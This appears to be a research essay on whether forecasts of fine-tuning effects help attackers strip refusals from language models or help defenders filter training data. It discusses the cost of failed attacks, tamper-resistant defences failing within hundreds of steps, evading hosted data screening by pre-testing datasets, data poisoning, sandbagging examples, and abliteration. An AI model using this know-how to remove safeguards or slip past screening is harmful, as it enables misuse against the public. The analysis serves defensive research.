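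The resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

This training is much more demanding than teaching a model to stop refusing. Somebody has to write or collect tasks at the edge of the model's ability, find a reliable way to score attempts, and build an environment where the model can browse or run code. The model must then make many attempts at each task, which normally takes far more compute than fine-tuning on a few dozen finished answers. OpenAI had the staff and training systems for this, which most attackers lack. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to what a well-resourced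 group could have achieved with gpt-oss at the time, though a better method might have got further.

A forecast could in principle save more money here, since each failed run costs more. But the tools described so far would be poorly suited to the job, because most of them predict the effects of training on fixed examples, and Zhang and colleagues' SAE-based score did badly when the training was reinforcement learning.

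### Better open-weight models

OpenAI's reassuring result depended on how capable open-weight models were in 2025. If a model can't do much harm, cheaply removing its refusals doesn't matter much, because an attacker would still have to add the harmful capability, which is expensive. That expense becomes less of a safeguard as developers release models that already have the capability.

GLM-5.3 seems to be an example. Anthropic's researchers tested whether models could take full control of programs in 100 open-source software tasks. The previous version, GLM-5.2, scored zero, so stripping its safeguards would have gained an attacker nothing on this test. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 scored 4%, against 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. In a second test, models had to build complete exploits for known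 bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

The first of those results is based on very few successes, but other evaluators also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the best American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that, in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

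By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this point in an essay summarized in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), and he thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the capabilities that help attackers also help people secure their systems.

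As models become more capable, each additional harmful request they answer becomes more dangerous, so even a small improvement in removing refusals would matter more than it did for Llama 2. But more capable models also attract more people who will modify them and share the results, as happened with GLM-5.3 within days, leaving little for a forecast to improve.

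## When would a forecast save an attacker real effort?

A forecast saves an attacker effort only if the failed runs it prevents would have taken more work than the forecasting. If nearly every run works, there are few failures to prevent, so forecasting is mostly wasted time. Even a mediocre forecast can be worthwhile if most runs fail or each failure wastes a lot of effort.

### What a success costs

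Suppose an attacker has many candidate datasets. A fine-tuning run on one takes effort c, including the test of whether it worked, and succeeds with probability p. Trying candidates at random takes 1/p runs per success on average, or five runs if one in five succeeds, so each success takes an average effort of c/p.

Now suppose the attacker first makes a forecast for each candidate, at a cost of f, and trains only on the candidates it flags as likely to work. If the share flagged is r, finding one takes 1/r forecasts on average and costs f/r. The run then costs c. If a share v of the flagged candidates succeed, the attacker has to go through this 1/v times, so a success costs

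(f/r + c) / v

Wang and colleagues' method of adding a dataset's average activations to the model took 449 seconds on one GPU, while fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on the same data took 2,519 seconds, so f/c is 0.178. For accuracy, we can use the 69.7% that Chen and colleagues measured for their data-reading forecaster, assuming it applies equally to runs that would succeed and runs that would fail.

If 22% of runs would succeed, the forecast flags 69.7% of those and 30.3% of the rest, so it flags a fraction r = 0.390 of all candidates. Of the flagged candidates, a fraction v = 0.394 succeed. Each success then takes the equivalent of (0.178/0.390 + 1)/0.394 = 3.70 runs on average, compared with 1/0.22 = 4.55 without the forecast.

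| Runs that succeed | Candidates flagged | Flagged candidates that succeed | Cost without forecast | Cost with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 95% | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| 22% | 39% | 39% | 4.55 | 3.70 |
| 5% | 32% | 11% | 20.0 | 14.4 |

These figures are illustrative because they combine the speed of one tool with the accuracy of another, and nobody has measured either tool on a real search for damaging data. The 22% is the share of Chen and colleagues' test cases in which some failure mode emerged, not the success rate of any attack.

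With these numbers, the forecast breaks even when about 55% of runs succeed. Above that rate, it takes the attacker more effort than it saves. At 90%, even a perfect forecast would be a waste, because each one takes 0.18 times the effort of a run and prevents a failed run only one time in ten.

Below a 55% success rate, the forecast saves the attacker effort, but never more than 31%, however rare success becomes. The attacker still has to make every forecast and do a full run for the 30% of failures that the forecaster wrongly flags as successes. A stricter threshold helps a little. If the forecaster caught only 50% of the successes but correctly rejected 89.4% of the failures, its average accuracy would be the same, and a success in the middle row would take 3.37 runs instead of 3.70.

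The runs also have to be expensive for the savings to matter. In the bottom row, the forecast saves 5.6 runs of 2,519 seconds each. That is about four GPU-hours, or $8 at $2 per GPU-hour.

### How long a forecast takes

The ratio f/c varies a lot, even for a single method. Wang and colleagues timed their method on two models and two datasets. The last column gives the success rate below which a forecast with 69.7% accuracy would save more effort than it takes.

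| Model and hidden preference | Forecast (seconds) | Fine-tuning (seconds) | f/c | Pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, pandas | 449 | 2,519 | 0.178 | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B, New York | 459 | 1,708 | 0.269 | 32% |
| Gemma-3-12B, pandas | 708 | 7,371 | 0.096 | 76% |
| Gemma-3-12B, New York | 657 | 5,643 | 0.116 | 70% |

If a forecast has accuracy a and takes effort f, and a run takes effort c, the break-even success rate is 1 − (f/c)/(2a − 1). At 69.7% accuracy, 2a − 1 is 0.394, so a forecast that takes more than 39.4% as much effort as a run can't save effort at any success rate.

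Fine-tuning times vary much more between datasets than forecasting times do, so forecasts save the largest share of time on long runs and little on very short ones. The method has the altered model answer every test question ten times, and anyone checking a finished fine-tune needs a similar test. With only 100 training examples, testing probably takes most of the total time, so a forecast would take nearly as long as fine-tuning and testing the model.

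Tools that rank individual examples instead require one large computation at the start. The gradient ranking of the Tulu 3 dataset took about eight GPU-hours. If such a ranking were as accurate as assumed above and 5% of runs succeeded, it would reduce the average number of runs needed from 20 to about 9. At 42 minutes per run, that would save 7.5 GPU-hours, roughly as many as the ranking took. Someone who used the ranking again would save GPU time overall.

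A forecast probably wouldn't help someone attacking an ordinary open-weight model, because fine-tuning attacks already succeed so often. Even when Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on everyday data, 61% of the fine-tunes raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points. A 10-point rise is a low bar for an attacker, but an attacker can also use openly harmful data, which works far more reliably.

### Models hardened against tampering

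Forecasts would be more useful to an attacker if a defence made most attempts fail, but existing defences mostly seem to make attacks take longer.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen defences and sorts them into two strategies. Some try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a compliant but useless model. The researchers applied six of the defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates.

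In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its score on StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they are for a harmful request, rose by 0.372 on average. The smallest increase was 0.022, so not every run would have satisfied an attacker. But on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data (1,125 steps).

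One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr-7B, whose harmfulness score never rose above 0.069. But the defended model was less capable from the start, scoring 42.5% on a set of general tests compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness reached 0.363 despite VAA, but capability fell from 45.5% to 25.5% by the end of the run.

Other estimates of how long defences last are lower. Casper (2025) said in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that defences added after the main training can withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning, and often only a few dozen. A review that Casper co-wrote gives a figure of several hundred steps when outside researchers do the testing, although the developers of defences often report thousands or tens of thousands. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained three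 models to keep refusing even when an attacker tries to edit the refusals out of the weights. The models resisted this editing well, but all three lost their refusals within eight steps of fine-tuning, the shortest attack the researchers measured.

Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, also tried removing the capability itself, using harmless stand-ins such as programming in Perl. If this worked, an attacker who removed a model's refusals would get a model with little dangerous capability. In five runs, they weakened the model's Perl without much damage to its Python or Bash. All five models recovered at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples.

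In the cost model, a defence that longer training can overcome raises c but leaves p close to 1. Forecasting which dataset will work saves an attacker almost nothing in this case, because most harmful data will work eventually. The higher c isn't much of an obstacle either, since 3,375 steps probably take no more than a few GPU-hours for a model of this size.

It is harder to say what share of individual attempts fail. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, and every one reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of its general performance. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and an attack, and reported the most harmful result. If only 5% of attempts had worked, 40 independent attempts would still have produced at least one success 87% of the time.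 So a perfect record of broken models is compatible with a success rate low enough for a forecast to help. (The search also learned from its earlier attempts, so it should have done better than independent guesses.)

The attempts in that search differed mainly in their training settings, though, and most forecasters compare datasets under fixed settings. Results can also depend on chance. Zloczower and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues in which changes such as a different random seed were enough to overturn the published results for two defences. An attacker can't use a forecast to find a seed that will work, but can just run the attack again.

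One result points the other way. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a defence that simulates a 300-step attack, records how it changed the model's parameters, and trains the model to keep refusing with that change added. The researchers attacked a small model for 2,000 steps with harmful data from three public collections. The table shows how often it then gave harmful answers on one benchmark.

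| Source of the harmful data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| The collection used to build the defence | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| Another collection | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| A third collection | 76.1% | 71.4% |

The choice of data changed the outcome by 20 points with ordinary safety training and by 53 points with PATCHER, so forecasting which data would work is more useful against PATCHER. But an attacker choosing among three collections could try them all, so a perfect forecast would save at most two runs. The defence also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and these results come from its developers' own tests, which outside researchers have often overturned for other defences.

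None of the forecasters described so far was tested on a hardened model, and there is reason to expect them to do worse on one. Some defences try to weaken the gradient of harmful examples at the point of release. A first-order gradient forecast made then would show little danger, even if the defence failed after a thousand steps of fine-tuning. Other defences scramble the activations for harmful text, which could make activation-based forecasts inaccurate. An attacker would also need a second forecast to predict whether the model would still be capable after fine-tuning.

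### Hosted services that screen data

On a company's fine-tuning service, the company may reject an attacker's dataset, and it can close the account, so the attacker can't just use openly harmful data and train for as long as necessary. Both possibilities lower p and raise c.

Restrictions on fine-tuning seem to make attacks less effective. Hossain and colleagues also tested a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. The full-strength attack reached a StrongREJECT score of at least 0.82 against every defence they tuned, but a tuned defence reduced the weakened attack's score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. The experiment used open-weight models, but the limits resemble those a fine-tuning service could impose.

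Luxi He and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on selected harmless-looking data could weaken a model's safeguards. More recently, Chen and colleagues found that training on 1,000 ordinary conversations that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter made models choose misaligned answers more often. Data that passes a content filter can therefore still be unsafe to train on, although the second result concerns misbehaviour in general and nobody had chosen those conversations to do damage.

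If the main drawback of a failed attempt is the risk of losing the account, the computing time for a forecast hardly matters, so f can be set to 0 in the cost model, which makes the saving larger. An attacker would then need an average of 2.5 runs instead of 4.5 at a 22% success rate, and 9.3 instead of 20 at a 5% success rate. Each avoided run also gives the company one fewer chance to notice something.

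Chen and colleagues' forecaster works without access to the weights, and one of the five models they tested it on, GPT-4.1, is hosted. So a forecaster with some demonstrated accuracy exists for hosted models, though there is little evidence of how well it predicts whether fine-tuning will make a model stop refusing harmful requests. The effort saved also depends heavily on how often attempts fail on services that screen fine-tuning data, which is unclear.

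### Expensive reinforcement learning runs

An attacker can strip a model's refusals without reinforcement learning, but may need it to make the model better at harmful tasks, as in OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. A failed reinforcement learning run of that kind can waste a lot of money.

An attacker could train for a while, forecast the final result, and stop the runs that look unpromising. This is better than a separate forecast because the early training isn't wasted if the run continues. If the trial costs f, a success costs

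(f/r + c − f) / v

Suppose the trial is the first fifth of the run, 5% of runs succeed, and the forecast is again right 69.7% of the time. A success then takes the equivalent of 13.1 full runs on average, instead of 20. If a run cost $50,000 (an invented figure), the attacker would save about $340,000 of the $1 million that a success would cost without the forecast.

The accuracy of such forecasts is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues' SAE-based score did badly on reinforcement learning. The forecasts that Zhao and colleagues tested, which also started from the first fifth of a run, couldn't reliably identify the runs that would fail, which this attacker needs to do. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but they suggest extending their approach to reinforcement learning, with forecasts from early checkpoints so that developers needn't complete every run.

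The saving would also benefit only a small group. Someone who can afford $650,000 for a success probably has experienced staff who can already judge from the early results whether to stop. A forecast would help them less than it would help a beginner, but a beginner couldn't pay for the runs.

### Poisoned public datasets

An attacker might plant damaging examples in a public dataset, hoping that developers will train on it. The attacker doesn't pay for the victim's training run, but doesn't control it either, and may never learn whether the attack worked. A failed attempt is hard to repeat, especially if someone notices it. A forecast could therefore be more useful here than in an attack on downloaded weights.

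Instead of using a forecast, an attacker could train an open-weight model on the poisoned data and see what happens, which takes little compute for a small model. A forecast would save them those test runs, though the saving is usually modest. It would be more useful if they wanted to cover many possible victims with different models and training methods.

Chen and colleagues' forecaster would suit an attacker in some ways. Its weakness at telling models apart matters less to an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model. The researchers also tested it on mixed data by adding sycophantic answers to UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. The forecasts stayed about as good when the share of sycophantic answers rose from 10% to 25% and 50% of the dataset.

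But these shares are high. An outsider would have to add more than 100,000 examples to a dataset of a million to reach 10%. The test datasets were also small, and Chen and colleagues say they have yet to test larger datasets or deliberately disguised ones. Wang and colleagues haven't tested their averaging method on mixed data, and it would probably miss planted examples that make up a small share of the data.

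### Automated agents that search many options

An AI agent that does machine-learning research writes a program, runs it, reads the output and tries again. It can write programs much faster than it can test them, so its developers have a strong reason to predict results. The strongest evidence that forecasts save effort also comes from these agents, though only for ordinary tasks.

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a machine-learning program and predict what it would print when run, including error messages and the final score. They trained it on 497,056 programs that agents had written and run, of which more than half had crashed and another 7% had run out of time. On new programs for the same 17 tasks, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best larger model without this training.

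The researchers then gave the predictor to an agent that compares four candidate programs at each step. When the predictor was confident about the chosen program, the agent usually used the predicted output instead of running the program, but it always ran programs with a new best predicted score. This reduced the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%, depending on the search strategy, with about the same final results. The saving is close to the cost model's limit of 31%, but this is partly luck, since the two situations differ in many ways.

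Some of the saving probably had little to do with prediction. In a control experiment with one of the strategies, skipping runs based on confidence took only 19% less running time than skipping them at random, for a similar final result. The predictor was also least accurate about programs that would run out of time, which are the failures that use the most running time.

Other groups have found larger gains. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that predicts which of two solutions is better before running anything. It reached its final performance six times faster than agents that ran everything, and its results were 6% better.

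None of this work involved safeguards. The tasks in Ko and colleagues' study are competitions such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. An attacker's agent would need a predictor trained on fine-tuning runs with known effects on refusal, and few such runs are public. Chen and colleagues' benchmark has about 5,000 questions, while the MLE-World predictor was trained on about a hundred times that number of runs.

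A predictor that worked well in unfamiliar settings would need fewer records of that kind. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) investigates whether knowledge from past experiments helps a model predict outcomes in a research environment for which it has no records. In Ko and colleagues' tests, the predictor was only 53.3% accurate on three tasks it had not trained on, though the larger models were less accurate.

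Agents may also reduce the need for forecasts. Much of the effort a person spends on a failed run goes into setting it up and working out what went wrong, and an agent can do both unattended. An agent targeting an ordinary open-weight model would probably succeed within a run or two. Forecasts would help it more in a search where each run is expensive and most fail, such as one that uses reinforcement learning to add a dangerous capability.

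## What do defenders gain from the same forecasts?

Forecasts that trace an effect to individual training examples can help developers decide what to change in a dataset, and several groups have used them to repair training data. A developer can already find out whether a dataset weakens refusal by training on it and testing the result, just as an attacker can, but the test doesn't show which of several hundred thousand examples are responsible.

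### Repairing preference training in Olmo

Goodfire's main repair involved Olmo, a family of language models from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 publishes the models' finished weights, intermediate versions, training data and training recipes. This let Goodfire change one part of the training at a time and compare the outcome with the official models (Ai2, 2026).

Bhalla and colleagues forecast that preference training on Dolci would weaken refusal, and found pairs in which the preferred answer complies with an unsafe request. To fix this, they looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then gave every answer in the dataset a refusal score based on how far its activations extend in that direction.

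The simpler repair ranks the pairs by how much more strongly the rejected answer refuses than the preferred one, and deletes the top 5%, or about 13,000 of the 260,000 pairs. The other repair, reward shaping, keeps every pair but adds an offset to the training loss:

loss = −log σ(m + offset)

offset = λ × (refusal score of preferred answer − refusal score of rejected answer)

Here m measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and λ is a negative number that sets the strength of the repair.

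How strongly the model learns from a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(m + offset). At the start m is 0, so without an offset this factor is 0.5 for every pair. If λ is −2 and the preferred answer scores one unit lower on refusal than the rejected one, the offset is 2 and the factor falls to 0.12. If the preferred answer scores one unit higher, the factor rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns less from pairs that reward compliance and more from pairs that reward refusal.

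The table gives average harmful-compliance rates over a set of safety benchmarks.

| Model | Before preference training | After | After, 5% of pairs deleted | After, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

For the two small models, these are the best results from several settings, so a developer should expect somewhat worse. But the researchers tried only one setting of each repair on the two large models, and the improvement there was at least as big. They did not run a control that deleted a random 5% of the pairs, though it would be surprising if that cut harmful compliance by more than half.

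Both repairs kept nearly all of the general improvement from preference training, but reward shaping made some models begin to refuse harmless requests. Olmo 3 7B answered 98.0% of these requests after ordinary preference training, 93.2% after the deletion and 80.4% after reward shaping. Reward shaping lowered the rate much less for Olmo 3.1 32B, from 100% to 96.4%.

Somebody who already suspected that Dolci weakened refusal could have computed the refusal scores without forecasting anything else. The broader forecast is more useful for problems that nobody would think to test for, but these turned out to be hard to fix:

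| Behaviour | Before preference training | After | After the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing which benchmark a question describes | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Crude fan fiction (rated 1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Invented links on sensitive topics (count) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsense physics (rated 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it required deleting 9,732 pairs. Deleting the examples that the forecast had linked to the fan fiction left the model slightly worse, at 3.91. Bhalla and colleagues found many more such stories in the supervised data from an earlier training stage, so the model had probably learned the habit already. Deleting the examples that teach a behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will stop, even when the forecast identifies them correctly.

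The forecasts succeeded for refusal, where problems may also be common. In earlier work, Goodfire found that preference training had made an Olmo 2 model comply with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction. The company has since built its forecasting method into Silico, a commercial platform for model developers, and is inviting them to sign up for early access.

### Removing risky examples from ordinary data

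For supervised data, the largest test is the one by Reddy and colleagues, who removed the riskiest fifth of Tulu 3 according to their gradient scores. They trained three small models on the remainder, with three random seeds each, and attacked them with an automated jailbreak that searches for a string of characters to append to each harmful request. These are the shares of requests for which the attack worked:

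| Model | Full dataset | Fifth removed by an AI judge | Fifth removed by gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo-2-1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Removing a random fifth also did worse than using the gradient scores, so the benefit doesn't come just from training on less data. The filtered models mostly kept their abilities, and they were also the hardest to break with a second attack, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns. But the jailbreak still worked on at least 30% of requests. Reddy and colleagues describe the result as a reduction of up to 22%, which is the relative change for Qwen and equals about 11 percentage points.

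*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranked training examples by risk, then tested the ranking by training on the riskiest examples and on the safest ones. It took 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtracted the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers to get a compliance direction. Each training example's score is its projection difference along this direction, the measure that Kowal and colleagues used for the "evil" trait. To save compute, however, *DataShield* uses the activations at the end of the request in place of those of the model's own answer. The score needs no gradients and no training.

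The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on parts of Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated this with a ranking by Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text. The table shows harmful-compliance rates on one benchmark, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Ranking | After training on the 1,000 riskiest | After training on the 1,000 safest |
|---|---|---|
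| Llama Guard | 55% | 40% |
| DataShield | 69% | 3% |

Average harmful compliance was 11% before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples raised it to 29%. An attacker who used DataShield instead of a freely available text classifier would gain 14 percentage points of harmful compliance, while a defender who made the same switch would avoid 37. Wang and colleagues' risk scores showed the same pattern, with most of their advantage over a text-based ranking at the safe end. Harmful text is fairly easy to recognize, so an attacker doesn't need a forecast to find some. It is much harder to tell which harmless-looking text is safe to train on.

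A developer usually can't afford to keep only 1,000 examples, however. In a more realistic test, the researchers drew 10,000 examples from each dataset and removed the riskiest 2,000:

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 | Riskiest 2,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
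| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |

(The table omits Qwen on Dolly, because its unfiltered results are identical to those printed for a different method on Llama-3, which looks like a copying error.)

Filtering prevented 29% to 86% of the damage but rarely came close to preserving the original safeguards. The choice of examples to remove mattered, since removing 2,000 chosen by an older gradient score left Llama-3.1-8B at 58.3% on Alpaca, hardly better than no filtering.

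The same experiments also suggest that an attacker has little need for the ranking. Training on all 10,000 Dolly examples brought Llama-3-8B to 79%, compared with 91% for the 1,000 riskiest. The ranking would have saved an attacker some training time and added 12 percentage points.

### Mixed results on UltraChat

Chen and colleagues forecast many kinds of misbehaviour besides lost refusals, but their attempt to filter data with the forecasts was less successful. Their program forecasts the risk of each kind of misbehaviour and passes the forecasts to a classifier, which deletes training examples that show the forecast misbehaviour. The program repeats these steps until no forecast exceeds the level expected for harmless data.

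The program deleted 244 of 1,000 UltraChat conversations. The researchers also deleted 244 at random as a control. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the share of misaligned choices on their multiple-choice tests.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
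| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter beat no filtering on all three models, but random deletion worked even better on GPT-4.1. Random deletion also doubled the damage on Qwen, although deleting a random quarter of the data shouldn't have much effect in either direction. The most likely explanation is that chance differences between runs are as large as the filter's effect.

They then audited the GPT-4.1 versions with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one AI model holds conversations with another, and a judge rates how concerning the second model's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. Each version went through 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns. Fine-tuning raised the average rating by 0.13 without filtering and by 0.09 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. In audits of at most 10 turns, the filtered version did slightly worse (0.31 against 0.26).

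Part of the problem may be that ordinary UltraChat data contains little for the filter to remove. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the data with sycophantic business advice, the filter produced statistically clear reductions in the added misalignment, of 26% on one model and 59% on another.

Even with planted data, some kinds of harm are hard to catch. In another test, a quarter of the examples showed deliberately poor work on programming tasks, known as sandbagging. Without the forecasts, the classifier caught 2% of these examples, or 9% with a more neutral prompt. With the forecasts, it still caught only 21%.

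### Screening by hosted services

A company that fine-tunes models for customers sees the data before training and can refuse it. OpenAI already screens such data with a content filter. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues developed DataShield with such services in mind, and Chen and colleagues' forecaster could work for them too. Both groups tested their methods on research datasets, so on this evidence, using forecasts to screen customers' uploads is still a proposal.

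These forecasts would be a poor way to identify attackers. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 uploads are malicious, the rest are harmless, and a forecaster correctly classifies 69.7% of each kind. It would flag about 70 malicious uploads and 30,270 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 435 would be correct.

However, a host doesn't have to work out a customer's intentions to act on a bad forecast. Fine-tuning on ordinary data often weakens a model's refusals by accident, and most customers would presumably want to know. The host could remove the riskiest examples or add examples of refusals without accusing anyone.

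A host also keeps the finished model and can test it before the customer uses it, which is more reliable than forecasting. If testing takes few resources, the forecast mainly helps the host avoid training models that would fail the test. The host can also use the forecast to tell the customer what to change.

### Data designed to fool a forecaster

Accidental and deliberate harm are different problems for a screening tool. Reddy and colleagues note that no adversary crafted the risky examples they found in Tulu 3. Someone trying to get past a filter would look for data it misjudges.

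The available tests cover only part of this problem. Chen and colleagues' ten flawed datasets had to get past an AI safety reviewer, but they weren't designed to deceive the forecaster. Neither was the Reagan dataset in *From Data to Behavior*, for which the activation-based forecast got the direction of the effect right but greatly underestimated its size.

Defenders will probably get worse results against someone who designs data to evade the forecaster. Gradients from the original models barely distinguished insecure code from secure code, even though nobody had designed that code to evade a gradient score. Springer and colleagues argue that some data can look safe at the first training step but cause harm later.

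An attacker who has a copy of the forecaster may also be able to test harmful datasets in private before submitting any. A forecaster that catches 69.7% of harmful datasets misses 30.3%, so the attacker would need to test about 3.3 on average to find one that passes. If they submit only datasets that pass, the host would catch none of them, although the forecaster is as accurate as before.

Keeping the host's forecaster secret would help, but perhaps less than expected. Risk scores that Wang and colleagues computed with one model also ranked data correctly for another, which suggests that different forecasters respond to similar features of the data. Data that gets past a public forecaster might therefore often get past a private one too. In that case, testing the finished model is a better safeguard, since it doesn't depend on what the data looked like.

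### Estimating tampering before release

A developer about to publish a model's weights would like to know how dangerous the model could become if others fine-tune it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the company investigated this by fine-tuning its Inkling models to bring out their worst-case capabilities. The company also ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organizations early access. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

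That study used real fine-tuning, as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss did. Forecasts could in principle extend such studies. A developer can't train on every dataset an attacker might choose, but it could forecast the effects of thousands and then train on the few that look worst. Replacing real fine-tuning with forecasts would be risky, because a developer can't withdraw released weights after an underestimate like the one for Reagan.

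Thinking Machines also suggests releasing models in stages, with hosted fine-tuning as one possible step before publishing the weights. This step would suit forecasting because the developer would see the effects of many different datasets on the new model, and forecasters need such records to learn from. The developer could also still stop a harmful run.

### Assessing someone else's training run

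Forecasts might also help outsiders check a developer's work. Chen and colleagues say their forecaster could support independent audits of training at leading AI companies. They cite a July 2026 article in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, called for third parties to assess training runs. They also mention Plan A, a policy proposal from the AI Futures Project that would have companies publish their training data but not their weights. An assessor could then use the data to forecast problems without having the weights.

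Goodfire's work on Olmo shows that outsiders can do something like this when a developer publishes everything. Using forecasts in the same way at closed companies is still a proposal. Assessors would need access to the data and forecasters that work on datasets much larger than the 1,000-example ones Chen and colleagues used in their tests. With the present forecaster, an assessor could reasonably ask a company to look again at a suspicious dataset, but a favourable forecast would be weak evidence that a training run was safe.

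### Who benefits more?

An attacker needs only one fine-tune that works. They can test each attempt by asking the model a few harmful questions, and a failed attempt usually costs only a few dollars in computing. Once they succeed, they can share the result.

Developers often fine-tune models for legitimate reasons, and each new dataset could accidentally introduce unwanted behavior, so they can use the same forecasting tool repeatedly. Once someone has ranked and filtered a public dataset such as Tulu 3, everyone who trains on the filtered version benefits. Developers also have more use than attackers for knowing which examples are responsible, because they want to keep the rest of the data. An attacker who has broken a model's refusals has no reason to care which examples did it.

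An attacker may need only a hundred well-chosen examples to break a model's refusals, whereas a defender has to deal with nearly all of the harmful ones, and the DataShield results show how much damage the remaining data can do. But attackers had that advantage before forecasters existed. The measured improvement over what each side could already do is larger for defenders, at least on ordinary data that nobody has tried to disguise.

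All of these benefits exist only if whoever trains the model wants to keep its safeguards. Screening can't protect weights that an attacker has already downloaded, because the attacker won't run the filter. It can only protect people who use models that honest developers have fine-tuned.

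## How have researchers handled misuse risk when publishing such tools?

Most researchers who publish these tools acknowledge that attackers could use them, but few restrict access. The closest precedent is an interpretability finding from 2024, which others turned within weeks into a method for removing safeguards.

### The refusal direction

In April 2024, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues reported online that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in their activations. Their full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, followed in June and covered 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

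The researchers argued that people could already remove refusals from open-weight models by fine-tuning, so their method made this only slightly easier and didn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights. They also disclosed that the method could remove refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing.

Other developers were sharing models modified in this way by May 2024. They called the technique "abliteration", and tutorials and automated tools followed. Hugging Face now hosts thousands of models whose tags suggest missing safeguards, though the tags don't show which technique produced each model.

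The researchers' judgement was right about determined attackers. Fine-tuning had already removed the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, so the new method saved an attacker at most about that much, plus the trouble of collecting training examples, which hardly matters to someone determined. But a simpler method also attracts people who wouldn't have bothered with fine-tuning, and nobody knows how many of today's modified models exist only because of the new method.

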